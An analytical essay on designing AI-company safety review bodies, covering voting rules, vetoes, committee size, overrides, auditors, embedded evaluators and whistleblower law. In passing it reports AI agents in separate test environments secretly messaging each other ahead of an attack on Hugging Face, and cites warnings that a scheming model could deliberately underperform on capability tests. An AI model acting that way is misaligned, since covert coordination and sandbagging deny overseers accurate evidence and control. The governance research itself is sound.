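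The voting rule also affects how much effort reviewers make. Zhao (2019) explains in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity* that the more votes a decision needs, the less reason members who lean against it have to study. A reviewer who already distrusts a model and holds a veto can refuse it without reading much. Persico (2004) found in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* that requiring unanimity to change the status quo can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough. Vetoes would stop the pivotal bribe, but they could also lead reviewers who had not done the reading to wrongly block more models.

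### Sagan's warning about extra guards

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* describes the three ways Sagan thought this could happen.

One risk of adding reviewers is a common failure, in which a fault in one part brings down the whole system. A second engine keeps an aircraft flying if the first one stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each new guard might be working for the attackers. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. The equivalent in a review group is a member who can do great damage alone, such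 as by leaking the model's files, but one vote in ten does not give a corrupt reviewer that power.

Sagan's other two mechanisms are shirking, where guards relax because they expect colleagues to handle any trouble, and overconfidence, where people take more risks because they feel protected. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspected shirking in the case of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews, but they may have missed the fault for other reasons, such as relying on the same faulty drawing. At an AI company, overconfidence could lead developers to test a model less carefully because they expect the review group to catch anything they miss.

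Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the shirking argument depends heavily on an assumption for which there was no public data. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each guard added takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every guard. Bunn compared this with versions in which each addition removes 15% or 5% of whatever effectiveness remains. These assumptions give the following chances that at least one guard succeeds:

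| Guards | 15 points lost per added guard | 15% lost per added guard | 5% lost per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | 99.8% |

Under Sagan's assumption, two guards are best and six are useless, which is hard to reconcile with the many sites that employ far more. With a 5% loss, adding guards always helps over this range. Nobody has comparable figures for AI reviewers. Bunn suggested measuring the effect on guards in mock attacks, and an AI company could similarly give groups of different sizes the same safety report with a serious flaw hidden in it.

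Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three mechanisms. Common failures made security fall as the guard force grew, and shirking made it fall further, but overconfidence alone did not make it fall. However, the simulation added guards without adding capacity to supervise them, so supervision was bound to get worse. A company that enlarged its review group could also spend more on checking for conflicts of interest.

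Bunn adds that having more people can make each person more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and he expected that they would be more likely to fight if they had enough colleagues to win. A reviewer with allies in the room may likewise find it easier to oppose an executive. Larger groups also make it possible to require two people for any dangerous task, as nuclear weapons handlers do. Bunn notes that Sagan was urging caution and did not recommend against hiring more guards.

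These effects depend on what damage one member can do and how much people rely on one another. They don't come from a voting rule, since guards do not vote. A company can change both the potential damage and the reliance without making the group smaller.

### Secrecy, speed and scarce experts

Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that the United States should have one president instead of a council. He wrote in *Federalist 70* (excerpted by George Mason University, 2019) that "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" diminish as the number of people in charge grows.

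Secrecy matters because the evidence about a dangerous model can itself be dangerous. A report on whether a model can help make a biological weapon may describe the help it gave, and a cybersecurity report may list security holes that nobody has fixed. A larger group is more likely to expose a bad approval, but it is also more likely to leak this material. Each additional person who reads the report adds to that risk, however they vote. A company can limit the risk by showing each reviewer only the parts they need, although this gives whoever edits the report a chance to remove inconvenient evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on redactions and on outside reviewers' access. Secrecy also protects wrongdoing, which is a drawback of a small group that keeps secrets well.

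Smaller groups agreed faster in an experiment reported in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014). Students at Oxford divided a sum of money that halved each time a proposal failed. Under majority rule, 88% of first-round proposals passed in groups of three and 75% in groups of seven. When everyone had to agree, the figures were 74% and 67%. Requiring unanimity in a group of three slowed it about as much as adding four members under majority rule.

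These students were bargaining over money and lost some of it with each failure, but a safety review that fails to approve a dangerous model has done its job. Delay is more clearly harmful once a model is in use and has begun to cause damage, or when a safer model is waiting to replace a worse one. A company could get most of the benefit of speed by letting any one of a few people halt a model while requiring more people to approve its release.

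Scarce expertise is a stronger reason to keep a group small if the group decides by majority. Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018) quotes research showing that moderately sized groups can beat both larger groups and individuals when some of the questions are hard. Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time about half the dangers, which are easy to judge, and 40% of the time about the other half, which are misleading. One reviewer is then right 60% of the time, a majority of five 63%, and a majority of twenty-five 58%. Beyond a certain size, adding reviewers barely improves the majority's accuracy on the easy dangers but makes it more likely to be wrong about the misleading ones.

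If only three people at a company can judge a virology test properly, adding ten colleagues with a vote each lets the ten outvote the three. This problem goes away if the three have vetoes or if the others only advise. But if everyone has a veto, any of the other ten can block a safe model they don't understand.

### One name to hold responsible

Hamilton also thought that dividing power makes it harder to know whom to blame. In a passage that Ross quotes, he wrote that having several people in charge "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility", because a leader can claim to have been overruled by the council. He expected a person who held power alone to be "more narrowly watched and more readily suspected", in the extract from the Bill of Rights Institute's *In His Own Words*. An executive whose name is on a release cannot say that the committee decided, so they may read the evidence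 more carefully. People tend to feel less answerable when others share a decision, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

In the text published by the National Constitution Center, however, Hamilton agreed with those who favoured a single executive but "a numerous legislature", because he thought large bodies were better suited to deliberation. Launching a model is an executive act, but judging whether the evidence shows it to be safe is closer to deliberation. His argument may therefore support having a larger group examine the model before one person makes the final decision.

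When one named person is responsible, anyone who wants to apply pressure also knows whom to target. If that person is the chief executive, as under OpenAI's framework, the person answerable for the release may also be the one who most wants it. A larger group can preserve personal responsibility if the company records each reviewer's vote and reasons. Each reviewer then has a vote to answer for, and in Dal Bó's model that raises the buyer's costs with every member. Recording votes works only if the record reaches someone who would object to a bad approval.

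Anthropic's May 2025 policy let two executives decide whether to proceed with a model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the February 2026 version also requires approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the decision to proceed rests partly on the model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. In those cases, a persuasive executive has to convince two more groups that the added risk is acceptable.

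## The case that power and independence matter more than size

People who favor large review groups and people who favor small ones both assume that reviewers reach their own decision and that it affects whether the model is deployed. Those who think power and independence matter more than size doubt that AI companies meet these conditions. They think a group of any size is weak if the company's leaders can overrule it, choose its members, set their pay or control what they see.

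A rough calculation with invented numbers shows when the third view would be right. If reviewers see the decisive test result for a dangerous model 60% of the time, object to 80% of the dangers they see, and persuade the leadership with half of their objections, the review stops 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 24% of dangerous models. Adding members until somebody objects to 99% of the dangers they see raises this to 30%, while giving the original group the power to block a release raises it to 48%. But if the original reviewers are timid and object to only 20% of the dangers they see, they stop 6% of dangerous models, or 12% if they can block a release. A larger group that objects 60% of the time stops 18% without any new power. The third view therefore works best for reviewers who would already object if they thought it would make a difference.

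Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an AI ethics board of outside experts that could not block anything. In 2022, the board voted eight to four against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, the chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools anyway. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project. One reviewer with a veto could have stopped the announcement. But the board's size still helped somewhat, because nine simultaneous resignations embarrass a company more than one resignation.

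*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists five main choices for a company: what the board is responsible for, its legal structure, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions are binding, and what resources it gets. The number of members is not among them. A company that took this advice would first decide what powers the board has and what information it can see, and then make it just large enough to cover the fields it has to judge.

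### Overruling the Safety Advisory Group

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, had seven experts grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI got a C for governance and accountability, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B. One of the main recommendations to OpenAI was to end its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

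The argument for ending the override is that a chief executive who wants a release can currently go ahead despite a clear warning. Reviewers who know this may also soften their advice, because they expect to lose an open dispute and want to keep some influence. The argument for keeping it is that the SAG's job is to look for severe harm, while the chief executive also has to consider what users lose if a useful model is withheld. A group that is blamed for accidents but not for delays may block too many safe models. As a compromise, the leadership could keep the override but would have to give the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) written reasons before the release. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often its leaders reject the SAG's advice, so outsiders can't tell how much the override matters in practice.

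Ending the leadership's power to overrule OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would also achieve less than it seems to. The SAG's chair can decide for the group, so the change would in effect give a veto to one person, whom the leadership appoints and can replace after a year. OpenAI would also have to require the group's consent for every covered release. Otherwise, executives could avoid a refusal by not asking.

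### A powerful committee with few resources

The SSC can halt a release, which the SAG cannot do. The September 2026 criticism by Not For Private Gain mostly concerned the SSC's resources and independence. All the committee's members were part-time directors. The nonprofit had hired people for its grants and general operations, but there was no public evidence that it employed anyone to help the committee oversee the company. The nonprofit also had no chief executive of its own.

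Without staff, a committee can ask questions but has little means of checking the answers, as the months before the attack on Hugging Face show. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed in May that AI agents from separate test environments were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On June 27, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. If a director had asked about it that week, OpenAI's staff would probably have given an honest but reassuring answer. An analyst working for the committee, with access to the logs, might have reached a different conclusion.

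OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, so the committee has good grounds to ask for staff. But staff whom the company picked and could reassign would have the same problem as the SAG.

The critics' other complaint was that the two boards had nearly the same members. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, but when the report came out, every nonprofit director except the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, so the nonprofit's directors were mostly supervising themselves. In safety and security decisions, the agreements allow the company's directors to consider only its mission and not the shareholders' financial interests. A director might therefore approve a budget that relies on a model's revenue, then have to ignore that revenue when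 making a safety decision about the model. The agreements require yearly training on these two sets of duties, but the budget would still depend on the revenue. One advantage of the overlap is that directors who sit on the company's board hear about its plans early.

The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, to have a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano seems to fill that place. *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that he joined the nonprofit's board but not the company's. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He added that joining was not an endorsement, and that the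 world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

Christiano's appointment answers part of the criticism, because the committee now has a member who once led alignment research at OpenAI and can read technical evidence without help. However, one director can't follow every training run, and Christiano did not mention any staff for the committee. People who hold the third view would probably prefer five analysts working for the SSC to five extra directors.

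### Several leaders with a veto each

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for the safety cases it wants before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The training team first writes a safety case, which covers how it trains the model to behave, keeps it contained and monitors the run. A different team member then writes a dissent report, pointing out holes in the case and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the run.

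This procedure requires everyone to agree, which is the condition under which Name-Correa and Yildirim found larger groups harder to buy. The dissent report also makes objecting part of somebody's job, so an employee needs less courage to do it. Under the guidelines, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, so an executive who wants it to continue can't succeed just by getting colleagues to ignore the alert.

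It is less clear that the leaders with a veto are independent. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) lists heads and vice presidents of research among both the reviewers and the people responsible for the runs, so some of them may be judging their own department's work. OpenAI also wants their performance reviews to cover the safety case and their response to any incident. This could make them more careful, but if the chief executive conducts the reviews and mainly values speed, a leader who vetoes a run may get a worse review. The person who writes the dissent report faces a similar problem if the colleagues whose work they criticise have a say in their promotion.

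Three vetoes also protect less if one person can dismiss all three leaders, because the same threat works on each. Outside access could help, because the guidelines let the SSC see the safety cases and give auditors enough access to check them. Neither 卜 nor IT之家 mentions a way for the chief executive to overrule a veto. If there is none, these leaders have more formal power than the SAG, though over training runs rather than releases. OpenAI was still introducing the guidelines when it published them and expected to change them.

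### A team and a board for internal models

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, has proposed two bodies to govern models that only a company's own staff can use: an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors*). The team would keep the board up to date on what the models can do and on new uses that staff find for them. The board would make the final decision on whether and how to deploy a model internally.

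Before that decision, qualified experts would test the model, especially for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The results would determine which employees and AI systems could use the model, and for what. For example, a security research team might get full access, and the sales team little or none.

After approval, the board could still review daily use, audit permissions after a near miss and call in outside assessors. Software would track how people used the model and could automatically lock out anyone who broke the rules. The company would keep detailed records for later review, perhaps by inspectors stationed on site, as in the nuclear industry. Stix and colleagues suggest that the board might consist of outsiders or be a team within a government agency. Either way, the company's executives would have less control over the careers of board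 members than over those of SAG members.

Such a board would have much better information than the SSC, but it would also need much more labour. Part-time directors could not review a model's use every day, so most of that work would fall to the team. If the team worked for executives who wanted the model used, it could mislead the board just as a faulty Capabilities Report could mislead the SSC. The model itself might also produce false evidence. Stix and colleagues warn that a scheming model could deliberately do badly on tests for dangerous abilities, in which case even honest reviewers with full access would see the wrong result.

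A government team would be independent of the company but not of the government. Officials who wanted a model for military use might push for its approval, and the company would have little reason to resist. The proposal, subtitled a primer, leaves many details to later research, and it is still unclear how well such a board would work inside an AI company.

### Auditors and outside assessors

An internal audit department checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board of directors rather than to the executives whose work it examines. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Schuett (2023) argued that auditors could find risk controls that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

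Auditors, who would not vote on a release, might pick ten past approvals and compare the reports that reviewers read with the original test results, to see whether anyone had left something out. Knowing this could happen might keep the report writers honest. Schuett also noted that audits slow a company down, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on the auditors' skill. The company still pays their salaries, and few people can audit a test for biological weapons. Auditors often check decisions after they are made, so they may find a false approval only once the model is in use.

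Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside assessors should work alongside developers while a model is still in training. Outsiders used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and an outsider can't judge those by testing the model alone. Apollo concluded that assessors need the same access as employees.

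Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised employee-level access on September 12, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Two months later, OpenAI announced its pilot with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with limits on what it may access. The team will study whether training encourages models to undermine the company's control over them, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether it could be detected in the models' reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

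NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agreed that it fell short of the pledge, but welcomed it because the partners were credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to start it. He wrote that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under a separate agreement, the White House Accord.

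These assessors don't owe their jobs to OpenAI, which makes them harder to threaten than its employees. But they need its permission to come back, and an organisation that hopes to turn a pilot into a permanent arrangement has a reason to avoid offending the company. OpenAI also has a lot of influence over the terms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, and that one of the principles gives it time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, but for a disputed release it could mean that the public reads the warning after the model is out.

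OpenAI has also set rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. Perhaps the most useful protection is Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refused to show its assessors something important, they could tell readers how limited their access had been. This would make it harder for the company to cite their involvement as proof of safety, though it would not stop a release.

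### Legal protection for people who speak up

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from silencing or punishing certain employees who report serious dangers. The protection covers people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that should include many reviewers. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

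The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous channel for internal reports, which they must normally pass on to their officers and directors every quarter.

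Such protection makes each additional insider more valuable. In the earlier example with twenty insiders, increasing each one's chance of speaking up from 1% to 5% raised the chance of exposure from 18% to 64%. Doubling the group to forty while keeping each person's chance at 1% would raise it only to 33%.

The law has gaps, however. A reviewer who finds too little evidence of safety may not be protected, because missing evidence is not yet a specific danger. The act does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper. An engineer outside the safety teams who finds a hidden test result may not be covered either, though other California laws protect some reports of lawbreaking. A lawsuit may also take years, much longer than the days it takes to release a model.

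Written protections can also fail in practice. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but found that the company undermined it by suppressing dissent, including by enforcing an agreement that forbade criticism. Employees who have watched a company do this to a former colleague may not trust its anonymous reporting channel.

### Who would get the veto

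The main objection to the third view is that giving a reviewer more power also gives executives more reason to care who the reviewer is. A chief executive may be happy to have an outspoken critic as an adviser, since advice is easy to ignore, but would think harder before letting the same person block a release worth billions of dollars. The company might therefore end up replacing an independent adviser with a compliant reviewer who has a veto.

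Suppose an independent adviser warns against 90% of dangerous models and the leadership listens half the time, so that the adviser stops 45% of them. With a veto, an independent reviewer would stop 90%, and a compliant one perhaps 20%. If *q* is the chance that the company gives the post to someone independent, the veto is an improvement when

0.9*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) > 0.45,

that is, when *q* is above about 36%. But if the leadership listens to only one warning in ten, the adviser stops just 9% of dangerous models, and even the compliant reviewer does better. The objection is therefore strongest at companies where advice already works fairly well.

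Giving several people a veto weakens the objection, but it makes size matter again. If *q* is only 20%, one reviewer with a veto stops 34% of dangerous models, which is worse than the adviser's 45%. Three such reviewers would stop 71% if the company chose each separately and they judged independently. The real figure would be lower, because an executive who fills all three posts will tend to pick the same sort of person each time.

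OpenAI's record doesn't fit the objection very well. The SSC became more independent of management when it gained power in 2024, and Christiano, who had no intention of endorsing the company, joined it in 2026. But he joined seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, when the company still had to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. A company under less outside pressure might have chosen someone it was more comfortable with. The objection also applies only if the adviser was already independent. OpenAI's leadership already appoints the SAG, so giving the SAG a veto wouldn't increase leadership's control over appointments, though it would give leadership a stronger reason to use that control.

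One remedy is to take the appointment of the SAG's chair away from the people who want the release. For example, the SSC could choose the chair for a single term of several years and be required to explain any early dismissal to the attorneys general. The chair could then no longer hope to win reappointment by pleasing the chief executive. But anyone who wanted a compliant chair would try to influence the SSC instead, and most of its members also sit on the company's board.

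Job security protects bad reviewers as well as good ones. If the chair blocked one safe model after another, the company might have to wait years to replace them. Job security also doesn't guarantee that reviewers will use a veto. A reviewer used to the pace of launches that David Robinson criticised may hesitate to stop the next one, even if nobody can fire them for it.

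## How the voting rule changes the effect of adding reviewers

Whether extra reviewers make a false approval less likely depends on how many of them have to say yes. Take a model that should be stopped. Each of n reviewers has a probability p of being captured, whatever happens to the others, and captured reviewers approve the model. The rest see the danger and vote against it. The chance of a false approval is then:

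- pⁿ if all must agree, because every reviewer has to be captured.
- the sum of C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ over every j that makes a majority, if a majority decides. C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j reviewers out of n.
- 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ if any one reviewer can approve, because the group stops the model only if nobody is captured.

| Rule | 3 reviewers, p = 0.3 | 9 reviewers, p = 0.3 | 3 reviewers, p = 0.6 | 9 reviewers, p = 0.6 |
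|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must approve | 2.7% | 0.002% | 22% | 1% |
| Majority | 22% | 10% | 65% | 73% |
| Any one can approve | 66% | 96% | 94% | 99.97% |

Each added reviewer with a veto multiplies the chance of a false approval by p, the chance that a single reviewer wrongly approves. Adding members to a majority vote either lowers the chance of a false approval slowly or raises it. When p is 0.3, a majority group needs 21 members to do as well as three reviewers with vetoes.

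The voting rule also determines what an executive can gain by choosing the new members. An executive who added four loyal reviewers to a group of three honest ones would gain control under majority rule, but would gain nothing if every member had a veto, because any of the original three could still block deployment.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The majority figures follow a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for voters who judge independently and all have the same chance, above one half, of being right. Under those conditions, a majority is more likely to be right the more voters there are (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. This is because the share of correct votes in a large group is likely to be close to each voter's chance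 of being right, which is above one half.

When p is 0.3, each reviewer is right about a dangerous model 70% of the time, so adding reviewers makes a majority vote more likely to reach the right decision. When p is 0.6, each reviewer is right only 40% of the time, and adding reviewers makes the wrong decision more likely. Group size makes no difference when p is 0.5.

Adding reviewers to a majority vote helps catch dangerous models only if each reviewer is usually right about the dangerous ones, not just about models overall. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, and a reviewer judges 95% of the safe ones correctly but only 40% of the dangerous ones, and so is right about 90% of the time overall. A majority of nine such reviewers is right 93% of the time, but it approves 73% of the dangerous models, compared with 60% for a single reviewer. A company that checked only the group's overall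 record would conclude that enlarging it had worked. The theorem also assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, but shared evidence usually makes them correlated.

### What vetoes cost

Reviewers sometimes object to safe models too. Suppose the average reviewer objects to 10% of safe models, counting captured reviewers, who never object. If each reviewer has a veto, three reviewers block 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of safe models, and nine block 61%.

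Increasing the number of reviewers with a veto from three to nine stops 2.7 more of every hundred dangerous models. If nine models in ten are safe, it also blocks about 114 more safe models for each additional dangerous one it stops. That might be worthwhile if the danger is a pandemic, but hardly if it is embarrassing answers.

A company does not have to choose between a bare majority and a veto for everyone. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analysed committees that approve a project when at least k of their n members do. Applied to nine reviewers with the same error rates, and p at 0.3, their formula gives:

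| Approvals needed out of 9 | Dangerous models approved | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 23% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 61% |

Requiring seven approvals out of nine lets through fewer dangerous models and blocks fewer safe ones than giving each of three reviewers a veto, which approves 2.7% of dangerous models and blocks 27% of safe ones. This is probably the best argument for a larger group in the theory of voting rules. But the company has to raise the number of required approvals as it adds members. If it went from three reviewers to nine and still required only three approvals, it would approve 54% of dangerous models instead of 2.7%. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best number of required approvals rises with the size of the committee, but by less than the number of members added.

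The best rule also depends on how much worse a false approval is than a false block. In this example, with one model in ten dangerous, requiring seven of the nine reviewers to approve is best if a false approval is between about 19 and 400 times as bad. Requiring eight is best from there up to about 8,400 times, and requiring all nine is best only above that. A ratio in the thousands is easy to defend for harms as severe as those OpenAI's framework covers.

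### Why leaders weaken vetoes

Strict voting rules are hard to keep because they block many safe models. If a company proposes twenty models, two of them dangerous, nine reviewers who each hold a veto will almost certainly block both, but they will also block about eleven safe ones, so most of their refusals will be mistakes. An executive who has seen several safe models miss their launch can easily argue that the next objection is also mistaken, and will usually be right.

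Executives may also disagree with reviewers about how common dangerous models are. Sah and Stiglitz prove that a committee should require fewer approvals when the projects it judges are better on average. If a false approval is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, the nine reviewers should need eight approvals when one model in ten is dangerous, but seven when one in a hundred is. A chief executive who believes the lower figure has an honest reason to loosen the rule, and a long run without accidents will seem to confirm that belief.

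The usual way to loosen a veto is to let somebody override it, but this can undo nearly all of its benefit. Suppose leaders override half of all refusals and cannot tell correct refusals from mistaken ones. Half of the dangerous models then get through even if each of nine reviewers has a veto, compared with 22% if three reviewers decide by simple majority and nobody can override them. A company that finds nine vetoes intolerable would do better to require approval from seven of the nine reviewers and allow no overrides.

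False alarms can also do less harm when an objection leads to stronger safeguards or a narrower launch instead of blocking the release. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it has sometimes treated models as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule this out. If that turns out to be a mistake, the company may have added unnecessary safeguards but can still release the model. Leaders have less reason to take away reviewers' power to object if objections don't normally block a release.

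### Approval in sequence and approval by any one unit

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of arranging a pair of reviewers. In a hierarchy, the second reviewer sees only the projects the first has approved, and a project passes only if both approve it. In a polyarchy, a project that one reviewer rejects goes to the other, and either can approve it. If each reviewer approves a given project with probability p, it passes with probability p² in the hierarchy and p(2 − p) in the polyarchy. With the error rates used above, the hierarchy approves 9% of dangerous models and blocks 19% of safe ones, while the polyarchy approves 51% of dangerous models and blocks 1% of safe ones.

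The two arrangements treat a project differently only when the reviewers disagree, so the better one depends on whether the projects that split them are worth having on average. If they are, either reviewer should be able to approve a project alone. In the example, about four in five of the models that split the reviewers are safe, because most models are safe. Approving them all would be right as long as a false approval was less than 3.9 times as bad as a false block.

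For ordinary investments, that is often true. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, found the conditions that favour polyarchies more plausible than those that favour hierarchies. But a bad investment usually loses only what its investors put in, while a dangerous model may harm people who had no part in the decision. The ratio for the most dangerous models is far above 3.9, so by the same argument a hierarchy is better for them.

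A sequence of reviewers applies the same rule as a committee in which everyone has a veto, but it takes less work. Three reviewers in sequence carry out an average of 1.4 reviews of a dangerous model, because the first often stops it, and 2.7 of a safe one, while a three-person committee always carries out three. But the sequence is slower, and Sah and Stiglitz note that delay can reduce a project's value when competitors act in the meantime. AI executives are likely to worry a lot about this delay, so they will be tempted to shorten the sequence.

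No AI company's published rules let any single reviewer approve a dangerous model, but a company can drift into such a rule. Suppose a manager whose model one panel has refused can take it to another, perhaps by describing it as a different product. With m panels of n reviewers, each with a veto, the chance that some panel approves a dangerous model is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ.

If each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of approving a dangerous model, a panel of three that must agree unanimously has a 2.7% chance of approving it. With five such panels, any one of which can approve the model, the chance rises to 13%. Sah and Stiglitz liken this arrangement to a market economy, and the situation is similar when several AI companies are each free to release a similar model. Multiple panels can still do better than a single reviewer. Two panels of two approve 17% of dangerous models and block 4%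 of safe ones, compared with 30% and 10% for one reviewer. But each further panel lets more dangerous models through, so a company that allows second attempts should limit them, or send the model back to the panel that refused it.

### How vetoes can silence honest reviewers

The discussion so far has assumed that every reviewer who sees a danger votes against the model. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* why a thoughtful person might not. When a jury must be unanimous to convict, one juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote guilty. A juror with doubts may reason that, if their vote matters, the others must have seen strong evidence, and so vote guilty as well. If many jurors reason this way, requiring unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent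 person.

For a review group in which all must approve, approving a dangerous model corresponds to a wrongful conviction. If nine models in ten are safe, imagine nine honest reviewers who each run a separate test that gives a reassuring result for 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones. One of them gets a worrying result. That reviewer's objection matters only if the other eight approve. If those eight vote as their tests suggest, their approval means they all got reassuring results, and the odds that the model is safe are about 8,400 to 1 even with the one worrying result. It therefore seems reasonable for the ninth reviewer not to object. In a group of three, the odds would be only about 12 to 1, and the reviewer would have much more reason to object.

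If every worried reviewer kept quiet, though, the approvals would carry no information and the reasoning would collapse. In the model's equilibrium, worried reviewers approve just often enough that none of them would gain by voting differently. If a false approval is 100 times as bad as a false block, the results are:

| Reviewers with a veto | Worried reviewers who approve anyway | Dangerous models approved | Safe models blocked |
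|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 2.7% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.26% | 41% |
| 9 | 35% | 0.41% | 46% |
| 20 | 67% | 0.52% | 49% |

Each added veto makes false approvals rarer until the group has five reviewers. Beyond five, both kinds of error increase. With nine reviewers, the group approves about 200 times as many dangerous models as it would if everyone voted based on their own test. But in this example, twenty reviewers who reason like this still approve only about a fifth as many dangerous models as three do.

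People do vote this way to some extent. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, subjects in groups of three or six each received private evidence. Under a unanimity rule, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own evidence pointed to innocence. The theory predicted individual votes well but group decisions less accurately.

The main reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000), relies on the possibility of mistrials and communication among jurors. If AI reviewers can compare test results before voting, the worried reviewer above can ask what the others saw instead of guessing. Objecting also has less serious consequences if it leads to another round of tests, as a hung jury can lead to a new trial, than if it settles the decision. It is less certain that vetoes encourage such conversations. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002),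 Feddersen said that unanimity seemed to promote discussion less well than some people had thought.

The worried reviewer also assumes that the colleagues who approved were free to refuse. In *When Consensus Acquits*, the political scientist Dewan studied a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Jewish law. If all the judges voted to condemn a defendant to death, the defendant went free. Dewan argues that this made sense if somebody powerful might have captured the whole court. One honest judge could spoil a conviction, so a captor who wanted to be certain had to control every judge, and a captured court would be unanimous.

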